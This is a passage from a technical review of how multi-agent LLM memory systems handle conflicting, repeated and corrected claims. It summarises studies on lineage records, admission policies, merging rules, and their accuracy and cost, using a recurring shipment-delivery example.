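However, allowing only one entry per family lowered accuracy on its own, from 82.5% to 65.1% in a larger comparison, and the model gave the old answer almost as often as before. The researchers suggest that the rule can also remove useful context. Accuracy recovered only when they added verified evidence to what the model read. In the shipment example, the rule works because B and C are in the store and rank high enough to take the free places.

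### Three ways a remedy can erase dissent

**Merging entries can remove a qualification.** Suppose the customs broker writes that the parts will arrive by 1 March unless customs opens the container. The wording is similar to the sales representative's notes, so a program could merge them all into "delivery on track for 1 March". The merged entry would omit the broker's warning, even if it listed the broker as a source.

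Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, measured how often memory systems lose one side of a conflict when they turn conversations into notes. They built 541 cases in which a fictional user's history contains a conflict that the available evidence can't settle, and tested four systems on them. The notes preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases for Letta, 69.1% for Mem0, 47.0% for A-Mem and 46.2% for MemOS. When the notes preserved the whole conflict, models recognised and explained it about equally well whichever system had stored it, so the differences arose mainly when the systems wrote or retrieved the notes. These figures cover the whole process of extracting notes from chats, so they don't show how many conflicts a merging program alone would lose.

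**Keeping only the earliest report can discard a correction.** Suppose the sales representative sends a second message on Wednesday saying that customs has held the shipment and it will miss 1 March. Whether the software keeps this correction depends on how it treats the two messages.

| Treatment of A's two messages | Yes | No | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the earliest | 1 | 2 | 35% |
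| Count both | 1 | 3 | 22% |
| Let the correction replace the first message | 0 | 3 | 14% |

In the tests by Shao and colleagues, the true answer never changes, and a source's later report is just another reading with no more authority than the first. Their figures for the harm done by keeping the earliest report therefore leave out the harm of ignoring corrections.

Keeping the latest entry can also fail. Friday's weekly digest repeats the sales representative's original claim, so this rule would keep that claim over Wednesday's correction. The software has to compare the dates of the original messages instead, which requires lineage.

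**Overstated lineage can put independent witnesses in one family.** If the log wrongly links the port clerk's note to the dispatcher's, their two objections count as one, and a program that allows one entry per family also drops one of the notes from the list. If the log also links both notes to the sales representative's message, all seven entries fall into one family and the program keeps only one of them. If it keeps one of A's five entries, the probability of delivery returns to 65%, and nothing in the list shows the model that anyone objected.

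Li, Yao and colleagues tested their full system with errors in the family labels and found almost the same small gain as with correct labels. This is only mildly reassuring, because each question had one verified answer. An error that hid one of two independent sources would not have shown up in the results.

### How teams of agents lose conflicting facts

A conflict can also disappear before any of these remedies applies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, traced how this happens when a lead agent divides reading among workers. They used 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a public set of legal tasks for agents. In each, agents review a company's documents and write a report on possible problems. The researchers planted 73 conflicts by changing a figure, such as annual revenue, in some documents but not others. They did not tell the agents to look for these conflicts.

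Three models did every task twice under each of three arrangements, giving 438 observations per arrangement. In the first, one agent did all the work. In the second, a lead agent could choose whether to use workers. In the third, the lead had to use workers and could not open the documents itself. The table shows how often both conflicting figures were present at each stage, and how often the final report pointed out the conflict.

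| Stage | One agent | Optional workers | Required workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the agents read | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers' reports | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Evidence available to the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Conflict correctly flagged | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When workers were required, the team read more of the conflicting pairs than a single agent did but flagged fewer. The largest loss came when workers reported to the lead. They had read both figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106. The single agent lost most of its pairs later, when writing the report, where it often left out at least one figure despite having both in its context.

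A worker that reads only one figure has nothing to compare it with, so the figure looks unremarkable. When the two figures were split between workers, the workers' reports omitted at least one 73.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% when one worker had read both. The next table compares how often the team and the single agent flagged the same conflicts.

| How the team read the two figures | Cases | Team flagged the conflict | Single agent flagged the conflict |
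|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

Leads sometimes missed a conflict even when they had both conflicting figures. They flagged 72.2% of the conflicts when one worker had supplied both figures, but only 17.1% when the figures came from different contributors. The second percentage is based on just 35 cases, but it suggests that a reading model may overlook a contradiction between two retrieved entries if nothing links them.

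The study has other limits. The agents chose which pairs to split, so the conflicts in those pairs may have been harder to spot. Requiring delegation also changed several things at once, including which agents could open the documents. Requiring it reduced detection by 5.5 percentage points in each of the two GPT models but raised it by 2.1 points in Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers also found three cases in which the model that graded the reports had given credit for the wrong comparison.

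The agents in this study did not share a lasting store, and the researchers tested no remedy for double counting. But a worker's report resembles write-back, because later readers depend on what the worker chose to write down. A lineage record could direct the lead agent to the right document, but it could not restore a figure missing from the summary. Workers could instead store each important figure as a separate entry with its source.

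Overlapping assignments or direct access to the documents might also help. The optional arrangement allowed both and had the highest detection rate in all three models. However, the two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers almost never reported both figures. For these models, the result mostly comes from the lead reading the documents itself.

### Linking or replacing conflicting entries

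When both sides of a conflict do reach the store, the software can link them or let one replace the other. Current designs handle this differently:

| Design | Response to a conflict | What later agents normally read |
|---|---|---|
| *MindMemOS* (2026) | Archives the older entry and links it to the newer one | The newer entry |
| *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) | A small language model keeps or revises each entry, and the original text stays on record | The maintained text |
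| *Memanto* (2026) | Asks the agent to replace the old entry, keep it, or keep both with a flag | Depends on the choice |
| SurrealDB's *Provenance and traceability* | Records uncertainty if the sources differ, but lets an update from the same stream replace the old fact | The current view, with sources |
| Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse* | Groups the conflicting claims in a conflict record | A chosen claim or an open conflict |

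Replacing an old entry with a new one works well when the fact has changed, and it gives the reading model a shorter, cleaner context. But always keeping the newest entry is dangerous when agents write their own outputs back to the store. Suppose a dispatcher disputes a delivery on Wednesday, and on Thursday a checking agent writes "delivery confirmed" based on an older report. The dispatcher's independent report is then replaced by a restatement of the older one. An archived copy would let an auditor find the mistake later, but an agent that needs the objection on Friday won't see it.

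The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) separates three situations that such a rule treats alike: a new state replaces an old one, a user corrects an error, or two statements hold in different contexts. The sales representative's second message is a correction and should replace the first. "The parts reach the port by 1 March" and "the parts do not reach the factory by 1 March" can both be true, so the store should keep both with their locations. The dispatcher's disagreement with the sales representative fits none of these situations. Neither person has authority over the other, so the store should link their claims until someone finds out who is right.

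SurrealDB comes close to this policy by distinguishing separate sources from updates in one stream. Like any rule based on sources, this distinction depends on correct lineage.

Volkov and colleagues tested the effect of keeping conflicts visible. They used 282 questions involving contradictory stored facts from MemoryAgentBench, a public test of agent memory. Every memory design was right 97.5% of the time when it had to choose an answer. Designs that kept conflicting values side by side revealed every conflict, while one that kept only the latest value revealed none.

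Keeping a conflict visible is useful only if the agent can respond to it. When Volkov and colleagues let the software decline to answer close conflicts, its accuracy fell to 64.9%. The software gave up about 92 correct answers to avoid one wrong one. But this test barely rewards caution, because the correct answer is usually the latest fact and is never "undecided".

*MindMemOS* gives an example from the same benchmark. When a model was asked what the manga artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for, it first answered *Rurouni Kenshin*, his actual best-known work. After the software archived the older of two competing entries, the model gave the answer the benchmark expected. A system can therefore score well on this benchmark by trusting the newest entry even when it is false.

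In a second test, Volkov and colleagues let agents check a fact before acting. They ran 50 artificial tasks and gave every design the same number of checks.

| What the memory did | Success after checking | Confident but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept only one value | 60% | 40% |
| Kept both values but usually chose one | 80% | 20% |
| Kept both values and declined close cases | 100% | 0% |

A plain list of the conflicting values did as well as the special conflict record. These results support keeping both values and letting the agent withhold an answer, but they don't favour a particular format.

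Withdrawing a claim raises a similar problem. *StateFuse* can retract either one entry by its identifier or every entry that makes the same claim, including copies that arrive later. Retracting every matching entry is useful when A withdraws a message that other agents have restated. But if the dispatcher withdraws an objection, this method could also retract the port clerk's entry, even though the clerk made the same claim independently. For shared memory, it would be safer to retract only the entries that depend on the withdrawn source.

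Li, Yao and colleagues' full system removes outdated entries from the list when a verified correction arrives. When the correction was missing or unreliable, removing the old entries lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, even though they remained in storage.

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that rejected and replaced entries should stay open to inspection so that agents can learn from the corrections. They also warn that too much sharing can make specialised agents alike and spread the same mistakes among them, so they would keep some memory private to each agent. In the purchasing office, this could let an agent record its own finding about the shipment before it reads everyone else's. Their evidence comes from the records of one running system, with no controlled comparison.

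### Counting sources is separate from judging them

Allowing one entry per source puts a lone, unreliable source on the same list as a good one, but the model doesn't have to give them equal weight. Software can first work out which reports are independent and then weight each one by its source's reliability.

If source i is right with probability rᵢ, its report adds ln[rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)] to the logarithm of the odds for yes, or subtracts that amount if it says no. This assumes, as before, that the source is equally accurate whichever answer is true. In the shipment example, the three sources then give these results:

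| Reliability of A (yes) | Reliability of B (no) | Reliability of C (no) | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 65% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| 65% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 65% | 65% | 72% |

A port clerk who is right only half the time has no effect on the answer. A sales representative who is right 90% of the time outweighs both objectors because of that accuracy, whether the store holds one entry or five.

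Existing research and software also treat dependence between sources separately from their reliability. Shao and colleagues cite separate lines of work on estimating whether sources depend on each other and how accurate they are. SurrealDB stores a source's trust rating and lineage in different fields. Li, Yao and colleagues group entries by ancestry, then use a score that includes source reliability to choose which entry from each group the model reads.

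The reliability of sources is often unknown. The study by Yang, Xu and colleagues included 227 conflicts between sources whose relative authority was unclear, such as one between a written insurance policy and a spoken exception to it. Using a fixed ranking of sources always favored one side, even though the evidence did not justify it. An agent in that position should check the disputed fact or give an answer that depends on which source is right.

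When there are more than five sources, the software also has to choose which ones to list. Ranking them by reliability could exclude a dissenter with no track record, while ignoring reliability could fill the list with weak sources. Reserving a place for the best opposing entry would ensure the model reads at least one objection, though it could still give that objection little weight.

### Measuring whether a remedy protects dissent

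Average accuracy can hide the loss of minority evidence, because the majority is often right. Several published tests measure more specific failures:

| Measurement | Failure in the shipment example | Published test |
|---|---|---|
| How often the dissenting entry is retrieved | B and C are missing from the list | Li, Yao and colleagues, for a verified correction |
| How many distinct sources the agent reaches | The agent stops after reading A | *GraphEcho* |
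| How often both sides survive each step | The digest says only "on track" | Zhang, Yu and colleagues; Yang, Xu and colleagues, after extraction |
| How often the memory or final report reveals the conflict | The agent reads or writes "yes" with no mention of objections | Volkov and colleagues for memory; Zhang, Yu and colleagues for reports |
| How often the system gives a wrong answer when it could have declined | It confirms a delivery that arrives late | Volkov and colleagues |
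| How often a correction takes effect | A's second message changes nothing | Volkov and colleagues, on 13 small tasks |
| How often the software treats independent witnesses as one | B and C count as one objection | Bara, for merging by similar wording |

None of these tests includes both restatements and independent objections and then compares how the remedies perform when the minority is right and when it is wrong. The test by Li, Yao and colleagues comes closest, but its verified answer is always correct, so a system could do well by always trusting the newcomer. A fair test also needs cases in which the lone dissenter is wrong.

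The model's confidence also matters in such a test. In cases like the shipment example, "no" is correct only about 65% of the time, so a remedy that made the model nearly certain of "no" would shift its overconfidence from the majority entries to the dissenting ones.

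## Whether lineage records improve agents' decisions, and what they cost

Lineage records are worth keeping only if agents that use them reach better answers. *MAP-Graph* used them to reduce unsafe actions but did not count sources. Two studies come closer to testing whether counting sources improves answers, because they follow a claim from when an agent stores it to the final answer. Their results favour counting sources less than the shipment example suggests. In one, accuracy rose mainly because the software supplied the verified answer. In the other, a rule that used perfect lineage information stopped every copy but rejected true claims as well as false ones.

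### One entry per family and a verified correction

After their write-back experiment, Li, Yao and colleagues tested a remedy they call the Family-Provenance-Authority framework. It runs after retrieval and before the answer, and it leaves the store unchanged.

1. **Family.** The software groups the retrieved entries by source family and keeps one entry from each.
2. **Provenance.** It removes entries that a verified correction has replaced.
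3. **Authority.** It gives the model the verified evidence and tells it to prefer that evidence. It then checks the draft answer and may replace it with a short passage from the evidence.

The software chooses each family's representative by a score:

S = relevance + 0.35 × confidence + 0.80 × source reliability − 0.18 × ln(1 + writes + retrievals) − 4 × outdated

The last term is 4 for an outdated entry and 0 otherwise. The logarithm lowers the score of entries that agents have often written or retrieved, and nothing in the formula favours the entry closest to the source. In the shipment example, four later entries drew on the mail agent's first note, so agents have retrieved it at least four times. With one write and four retrievals, the note loses 0.32, while a weekly digest that nobody has retrieved yet loses 0.12. If the two are otherwise equal, the digest represents the family and the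 customs condition disappears from the list.

The researchers compared the framework with ordinary retrieval and three other ways of choosing entries, using 190 questions and four memory systems. Every method chose at most five entries from the same retrieved candidates. The table shows how often two models then answered correctly.

| Method | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 82.5% | 78.2% |
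| Penalty when the planted claim's family takes up too much of the list | 86.1% | 84.7% |
| Quality grade for each entry | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Ranking learned from labelled examples | 86.1% | 84.5% |
| Full framework | 92.0% | 91.6% |

The framework gained 9.5 and 13.4 percentage points over ordinary retrieval, and 5.9 and 6.9 points over the best alternative. The share of answers that repeated the planted claim fell from about 11% to 3–4%.

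In these averages, DeepSeek's ordinary-retrieval figure for each memory system is midway between its accuracy without write-back, 98.4%, and its accuracy after write-back, 64% to 68%. Half of the cases therefore seem to have contained no restatements and left almost no room for improvement. The gains also depended on the memory system. With the full framework, both models answered every question correctly in A-MEM and Mem0, but DeepSeek gained only about 2 points in the other two systems.

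### How much the verified answer contributed

Li, Yao and colleagues also tested the parts of the framework with DeepSeek. The last column below is the remainder, assuming no correct answer repeated the planted claim.

| What the software did | Correct | Repeated the planted claim | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 82.5% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Kept one entry per family | 65.1% | 9.5% | 25.4% |
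| Removed replaced entries | 82.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| Did both | 63.7% | 1.2% | 35.1% |
| Did both and added verified evidence | 91.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Also checked the answer | 92.0% | 2.8% | 5.2% |

Family selection alone lowered accuracy by 17 points. Removing replaced entries cut repetitions of the planted claim by 9.6 points, but the share of cases with a different wrong answer or no answer rose by 10.1 points. Adding verified evidence to these two steps raised accuracy by 27.5 points, and the final check added another 0.8 points.

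Because the verified evidence was the correct answer, the last two rows mostly show that a model answers correctly when software gives it the right answer and marks it as verified. The researchers did not test this evidence without the two lineage steps, so the steps may have contributed nothing to accuracy. In the purchasing office, an agent with a verified delivery date would not need to count notes about it.

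The experiment is also a poor test of the count-once rule. Each question had one planted claim and one correct answer, so there were never two independent sources to weigh against a repeated one. It is unclear what useful context family selection removed, because the other retrieved entries in the printed examples are background notes that don't contain the answer.

A separate test with faulty records supports the view that family grouping was not the source of the gain:

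| Condition | Ordinary retrieval | Full framework |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| Errors in the family labels | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| Correction missing or unreliable | 37.8% | 21.2% |
| Old claim doesn't conflict with the new one | 66.4% | 67.5% |

Errors in the labels made no clear difference to the benefit, which suggests that it did not come from grouping entries correctly. Without the correction, however, a small gain became a large loss.

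The framework can also lower accuracy when the model does not repeat outdated claims. With ordinary retrieval, DeepSeek repeated the old answer in 30.5% of shopping tasks and 39.5% of medical questions. The framework raised accuracy from 61.0% to 87.0% on the shopping tasks and from 58.5% to 85.0% on the medical questions. In travel planning, the model never repeated an old answer, and the framework lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 69.0%. A team should therefore measure how often its agents repeat outdated claims before it filters what they read.

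All of these tests used a single agent, and the benchmark supplied the family labels. Some of the planted restatements contained a sentence stating that they repeated the historical answer, whereas agents' own summaries rarely make their origin so obvious.

### Deciding which claims enter a shared store

Li, Wang and colleagues tested teams of six agents and applied the remedy earlier, when an agent proposed a claim for the shared store. An admission policy could admit the claim, request more evidence, leave the claim with the agent or abstain. Other agents saw only admitted claims. After six rounds, a separate model answered a question using only the store.

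The researchers wrote all the scenarios and fixed the lineage of every source text in advance:

- **Agreement.** One agent receives a claim, and in half the scenarios another agent receives independent support for it.
- **Conflict.** Two agents receive incompatible claims, such as two names for the new head of a county board. Two rounds later, an official record confirms one of them.
- **Context.** A later source makes sense only together with an earlier background fact.
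- **Two sources.** One agent receives a claim and, in the same round, either a copy of it or an independent report.

Each policy ran in 100 configurations with each of four models. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False final answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 44% | 73% |
| Majority vote among cited sources | 67% | 53% | 41% | 62% |
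| Language model as judge | 47% | 44% | 19% | 40% |
| Require an authoritative type of source | 12% | 35% | 6% | 60% |
| Require two independent sources | 25% | 11% | 14% | 17% |

The last column covers only scenarios that had a true answer.

Requiring an authoritative source worked best in this comparison, with false final answers in only 6% to 9% of cases across the four models. But this policy depends on sources being labelled correctly. The final model gave the false answer 70% of the time when the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as a register document, but never when they labelled it as web text.

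The two-source policy rejected a larger share of true claims than of false ones. Like the count-once rule, it groups near-duplicate texts before counting, but it also requires a second source before admitting a claim. It therefore gives no weight to a lone source, which the count-once rule would count as one report. Because of this extra requirement, the result does not show that counting sources is a mistake.

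The policy also failed to combine evidence held by different agents. In the agreement scenarios, it admitted nothing with any of the four models, even though a second agent had independent support in half of those scenarios. This is probably because the policy checked each claim against only the sources cited with it, and each agent cited its own. In the purchasing office, one agent would submit the dispatcher's objection and another the port clerk's. The policy would reject each for having a single source, although the two together meet its requirement.

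### What perfect lineage can and can't do

Li, Wang and colleagues gave the two-source policy the true lineage from the scenario to separate errors in detecting copies from errors in the policy itself. They also tried a version that treats two texts as copies if each implies the other. The table shows how often each version stored the claim, by whether the claim was true and what the second source was.

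| Second source | Claim | Similar wording | Mutual implication | True lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | False | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact copy | True | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | False | 72% | 10% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | True | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Independent report | False | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Independent report | True | 100% | 95% | 90% |

Filtering by true lineage stopped every reworded copy, while filtering by similar wording let most of them through. This is direct evidence that lineage can catch copies that simple text comparison misses. Checking whether two notes imply each other came surprisingly close to the lineage result without using any lineage, but it would still mistake the dispatcher's and the port clerk's identical notes for copies.

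True lineage did not help the policy tell true claims from false ones. With it, the policy rejected a true claim with a copied second source and admitted 95% of false claims with two independent sources. Lineage shows how many sources a claim has, but agents need other information to judge whether those sources are right. The percentages for true lineage are imprecise because each comes from only 20 configurations.

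The study offers limited evidence on whether restatements did damage. The researchers ran 60 configurations under the policy that admits everything, both with and without agents able to read the shared store. When Claude's agents couldn't read it, they proposed 2.2 claims per configuration instead of 8.3, so most of their claims had depended on reading the store. Yet the number of false claims stored only fell from 28 to 27, and false final answers from 27% to 23%. In these scenarios, the original source texts introduced nearly all the errors. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with a policy that counts support, where extra agreement could have let more false claims in.

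When the store contained one false claim and no true one, the final model repeated the false claim in 98% of 553 cases. When the store also contained one true claim, the rate fell to 15% of 160 cases, not counting another 46 answers that named both values. With two false claims against one true claim, none of the eight answers was false, and with three or more, 42% of 24 were. Overcounting would produce the rise from 15% to 42%, but the samples with several false claims are small, and the researchers did not assign the number of false claims at random.

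They also ran Mem0's usual merging on the entries. This removed much of the repetition, absorbing 67% of the admitted claims from Gemma's agents and 86% of those from Llama's. But the share of stores that held a false claim at the end barely changed, staying at 62% for Gemma and falling from 63% to 60% for Llama.

The researchers wrote lineage into their scenarios, but a real store would have to collect it, and agents' own declarations are a weak basis for doing so. When the store admitted everything, Llama's agents made 735 false claims in 100 configurations. A check for exact copies, citations of false sources and declared reliance on false entries flagged only 176 of them. Most of the rest repeated a falsehood without naming any source.

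### Passing the record from agent to agent

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a provenance record keeps a claim intact as agents pass it on. They used claims that the available evidence neither supports nor refutes, taken from a public fact-checking collection. Each claim passed through a chain of five agents, each writing a short summary for the next. In the text-only version, each agent received only the previous summary. In the other version, it also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return them in separate fields.

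The table shows the state of the claims after the fifth agent. The first two columns are averages over five small models, each of which did all five steps in its own run. In the last two columns, each step used a different model.

| Outcome | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
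| Contradicted the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Share of statements that were unsupported additions | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

These improvements are large, and they matter for write-back because an agent that preserves a claim this well would be less likely to drop the customs condition from the sales representative's message.

However, the claim's history probably explains little of the effect. When there was a record, 98.1% of claims in the single-model runs kept their meaning after the first agent, compared with 74.7% without one. About two thirds of the final difference was already present at that stage, before any other agent had handled the claim. The label "unsupported" may have made the models more careful, or the separate field for the claim may have encouraged them to copy it. Cao and Dou did not test the same format without the provenance.

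Agents can also preserve a claim's meaning and still make a bad decision about it. The claims gained no support between start and end, and the software neither checked nor blocked them. The agents worked in sequence without a shared store, so no agent could see several versions of the same claim.

The models did not always preserve the record. When every agent ran on the same model, between 84% and 94% of outputs at each stage returned all the record's fields correctly. Since different chains can fail at different stages, the share of chains with no errors must lie between 52% and 84%. In the sequence of five models, the agent running on Mistral returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time. The next agent scored 99.9%, but its output was compared only with the record it had received, which may already have been incomplete. Software can avoid these losses by attaching the record to the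 new entry directly, so that the model doesn't have to copy it.

### Measured costs

Checking a record can take very little computing time. *MemLineage* (2026), a design that protects agent memory by verifying lineage, took 0.72 milliseconds on one processor core to check and filter eight retrieved entries. A call to a large language model typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, so the check adds less than 1% to the wait. The timing test included no competing requests.

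Fetching lineage from a remote service takes far longer. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) measured MemClaw, a commercial memory service that several of them help to build. They stored 50 chains of four entries, each linked to the one before, then followed the links back. They recovered all 50 chains in full, with the correct writer for every entry.

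| Operation in MemClaw | Median | Slowest 5% took at least | Slowest 1% took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch one entry in a chain | 0.29 s | 0.49 s | 1.08 s |
| Write one entry with full processing | 1.84 s | 4.86 s | 19.32 s |

Following a whole chain took about 1.2 seconds, so an agent that retrieved 20 entries with chains of that length would wait about 24 seconds if the software traced them one after another. Tracing them in parallel would be considerably faster. Storing each entry's root sources when the agent writes it is better still, because the software then has no chain to follow when an agent reads the entry.

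The slow writes include all the processing that makes an entry searchable, and Margalit and colleagues did not run the service without lineage for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the delay comes from lineage. The chains were perfect, but the test program supplied every link, so the result shows that MemClaw keeps links reliably, not whether agents would record the right ones.

Rate limits can also break a lineage chain. MemClaw accepts at most ten writes per second from each customer, and earlier test runs that exceeded the limit lost parts of their chains. Lineage software therefore needs to retry rejected writes before it stores anything derived from them.

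MemClaw's duplicate check also discarded some contradictions that the service should have kept. In a test of contradictory facts, it rejected 206 of 400 writes as duplicates. Many had exactly the same content as an existing entry, partly because the test program varied its wording too little, but some were contradictions that differed from an earlier entry only in the disputed value. The duplicate check runs before the step that handles contradictions, so it can discard them before they reach that step. When both sides of a contradiction got past the check, the service correctly marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases.

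*Agentsensus* (2026) merges agents' memories of the same event in simulated stories and keeps a list of the agents who witnessed it. It wrote 22% to 44% fewer entries than the closest alternative. Writing entries took longer, but reading them stayed fast.

Provenance can also reduce how much a model has to read. *MoM* (2026) stores facts in a graph that normally shows only each fact's current value and keeps replaced values in the background. On a test of long chat histories, it was right 52.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the strongest retrieval method, a difference within the margin of error. It used about a quarter as many tokens, the word fragments that providers usually charge for. On questions about updated facts, the share of outdated answers fell from 19.4% to 10.9%. The saving probably comes from leaving out old values, so it doesn't show what counting sources would cost.

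Using a language model to judge each new claim adds one call per claim, so the total depends heavily on how many claims the agents propose. In 60 of Li, Wang and colleagues' configurations, Qwen's agents proposed 78 claims and Llama's proposed 2,002. That is about one extra call per configuration for Qwen and 33 for Llama.

Li, Yao and colleagues; Li, Wang and colleagues; and Cao and Dou publish no figures for token use, delay or storage. Margalit and colleagues report delay but not token use or storage. None of the four studies measures the resources needed to add lineage to a store that agents have already filled, or the staff time needed to correct wrong links.

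### An illustrative comparison

The following estimate uses assumed figures. Suppose a source label takes 15 tokens and the reading model receives 20 entries per question. Suppose also that the store has 10,000 entries, and that a language model checks them for duplicates one pair at a time, using 200 tokens and one second per pair. There are about 50 million pairs to compare (10,000 × 9,999 / 2).

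| Task | Labels or comparisons | Tokens | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 20 retrieved entries | 20 | 300 per question | Very little |
| Compare every pair in the store | 50 million | 10 billion | 579 days |
| Compare each entry with its five nearest neighbours | 50,000 | 10 million | 14 hours |
| Compare only where similarity passes a strict threshold | 500 | 100,000 | 8 minutes |

The last row assumes that 5% of entries pass the threshold, roughly the share that triggered a merge in *PlugMem* at a threshold of 0.7. Software can compare all the vectors quickly, so only the closest pairs should go to the language model. With this filter, merging uses a manageable number of tokens. The labels would use as many tokens as the last row after 333 questions, and as many as the neighbour check after about 33,000.

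Storing the links takes little space. If each entry lists five parents with 16-byte identifiers, the links take up 80 bytes. A vector of 1,000 four-byte numbers takes up 4,000 bytes, so the links need about 2% as much space as the vector.

Reconstructing missing lineage would take much more computation, which a team can avoid by recording each entry's parents from the start. Suppose each of the 10,000 entries has five possible parents, and software tests each one by rerunning the writing step without it, as Wang and colleagues describe. This requires 50,000 extra model runs, and it works only if the store has kept everything each agent read before writing.
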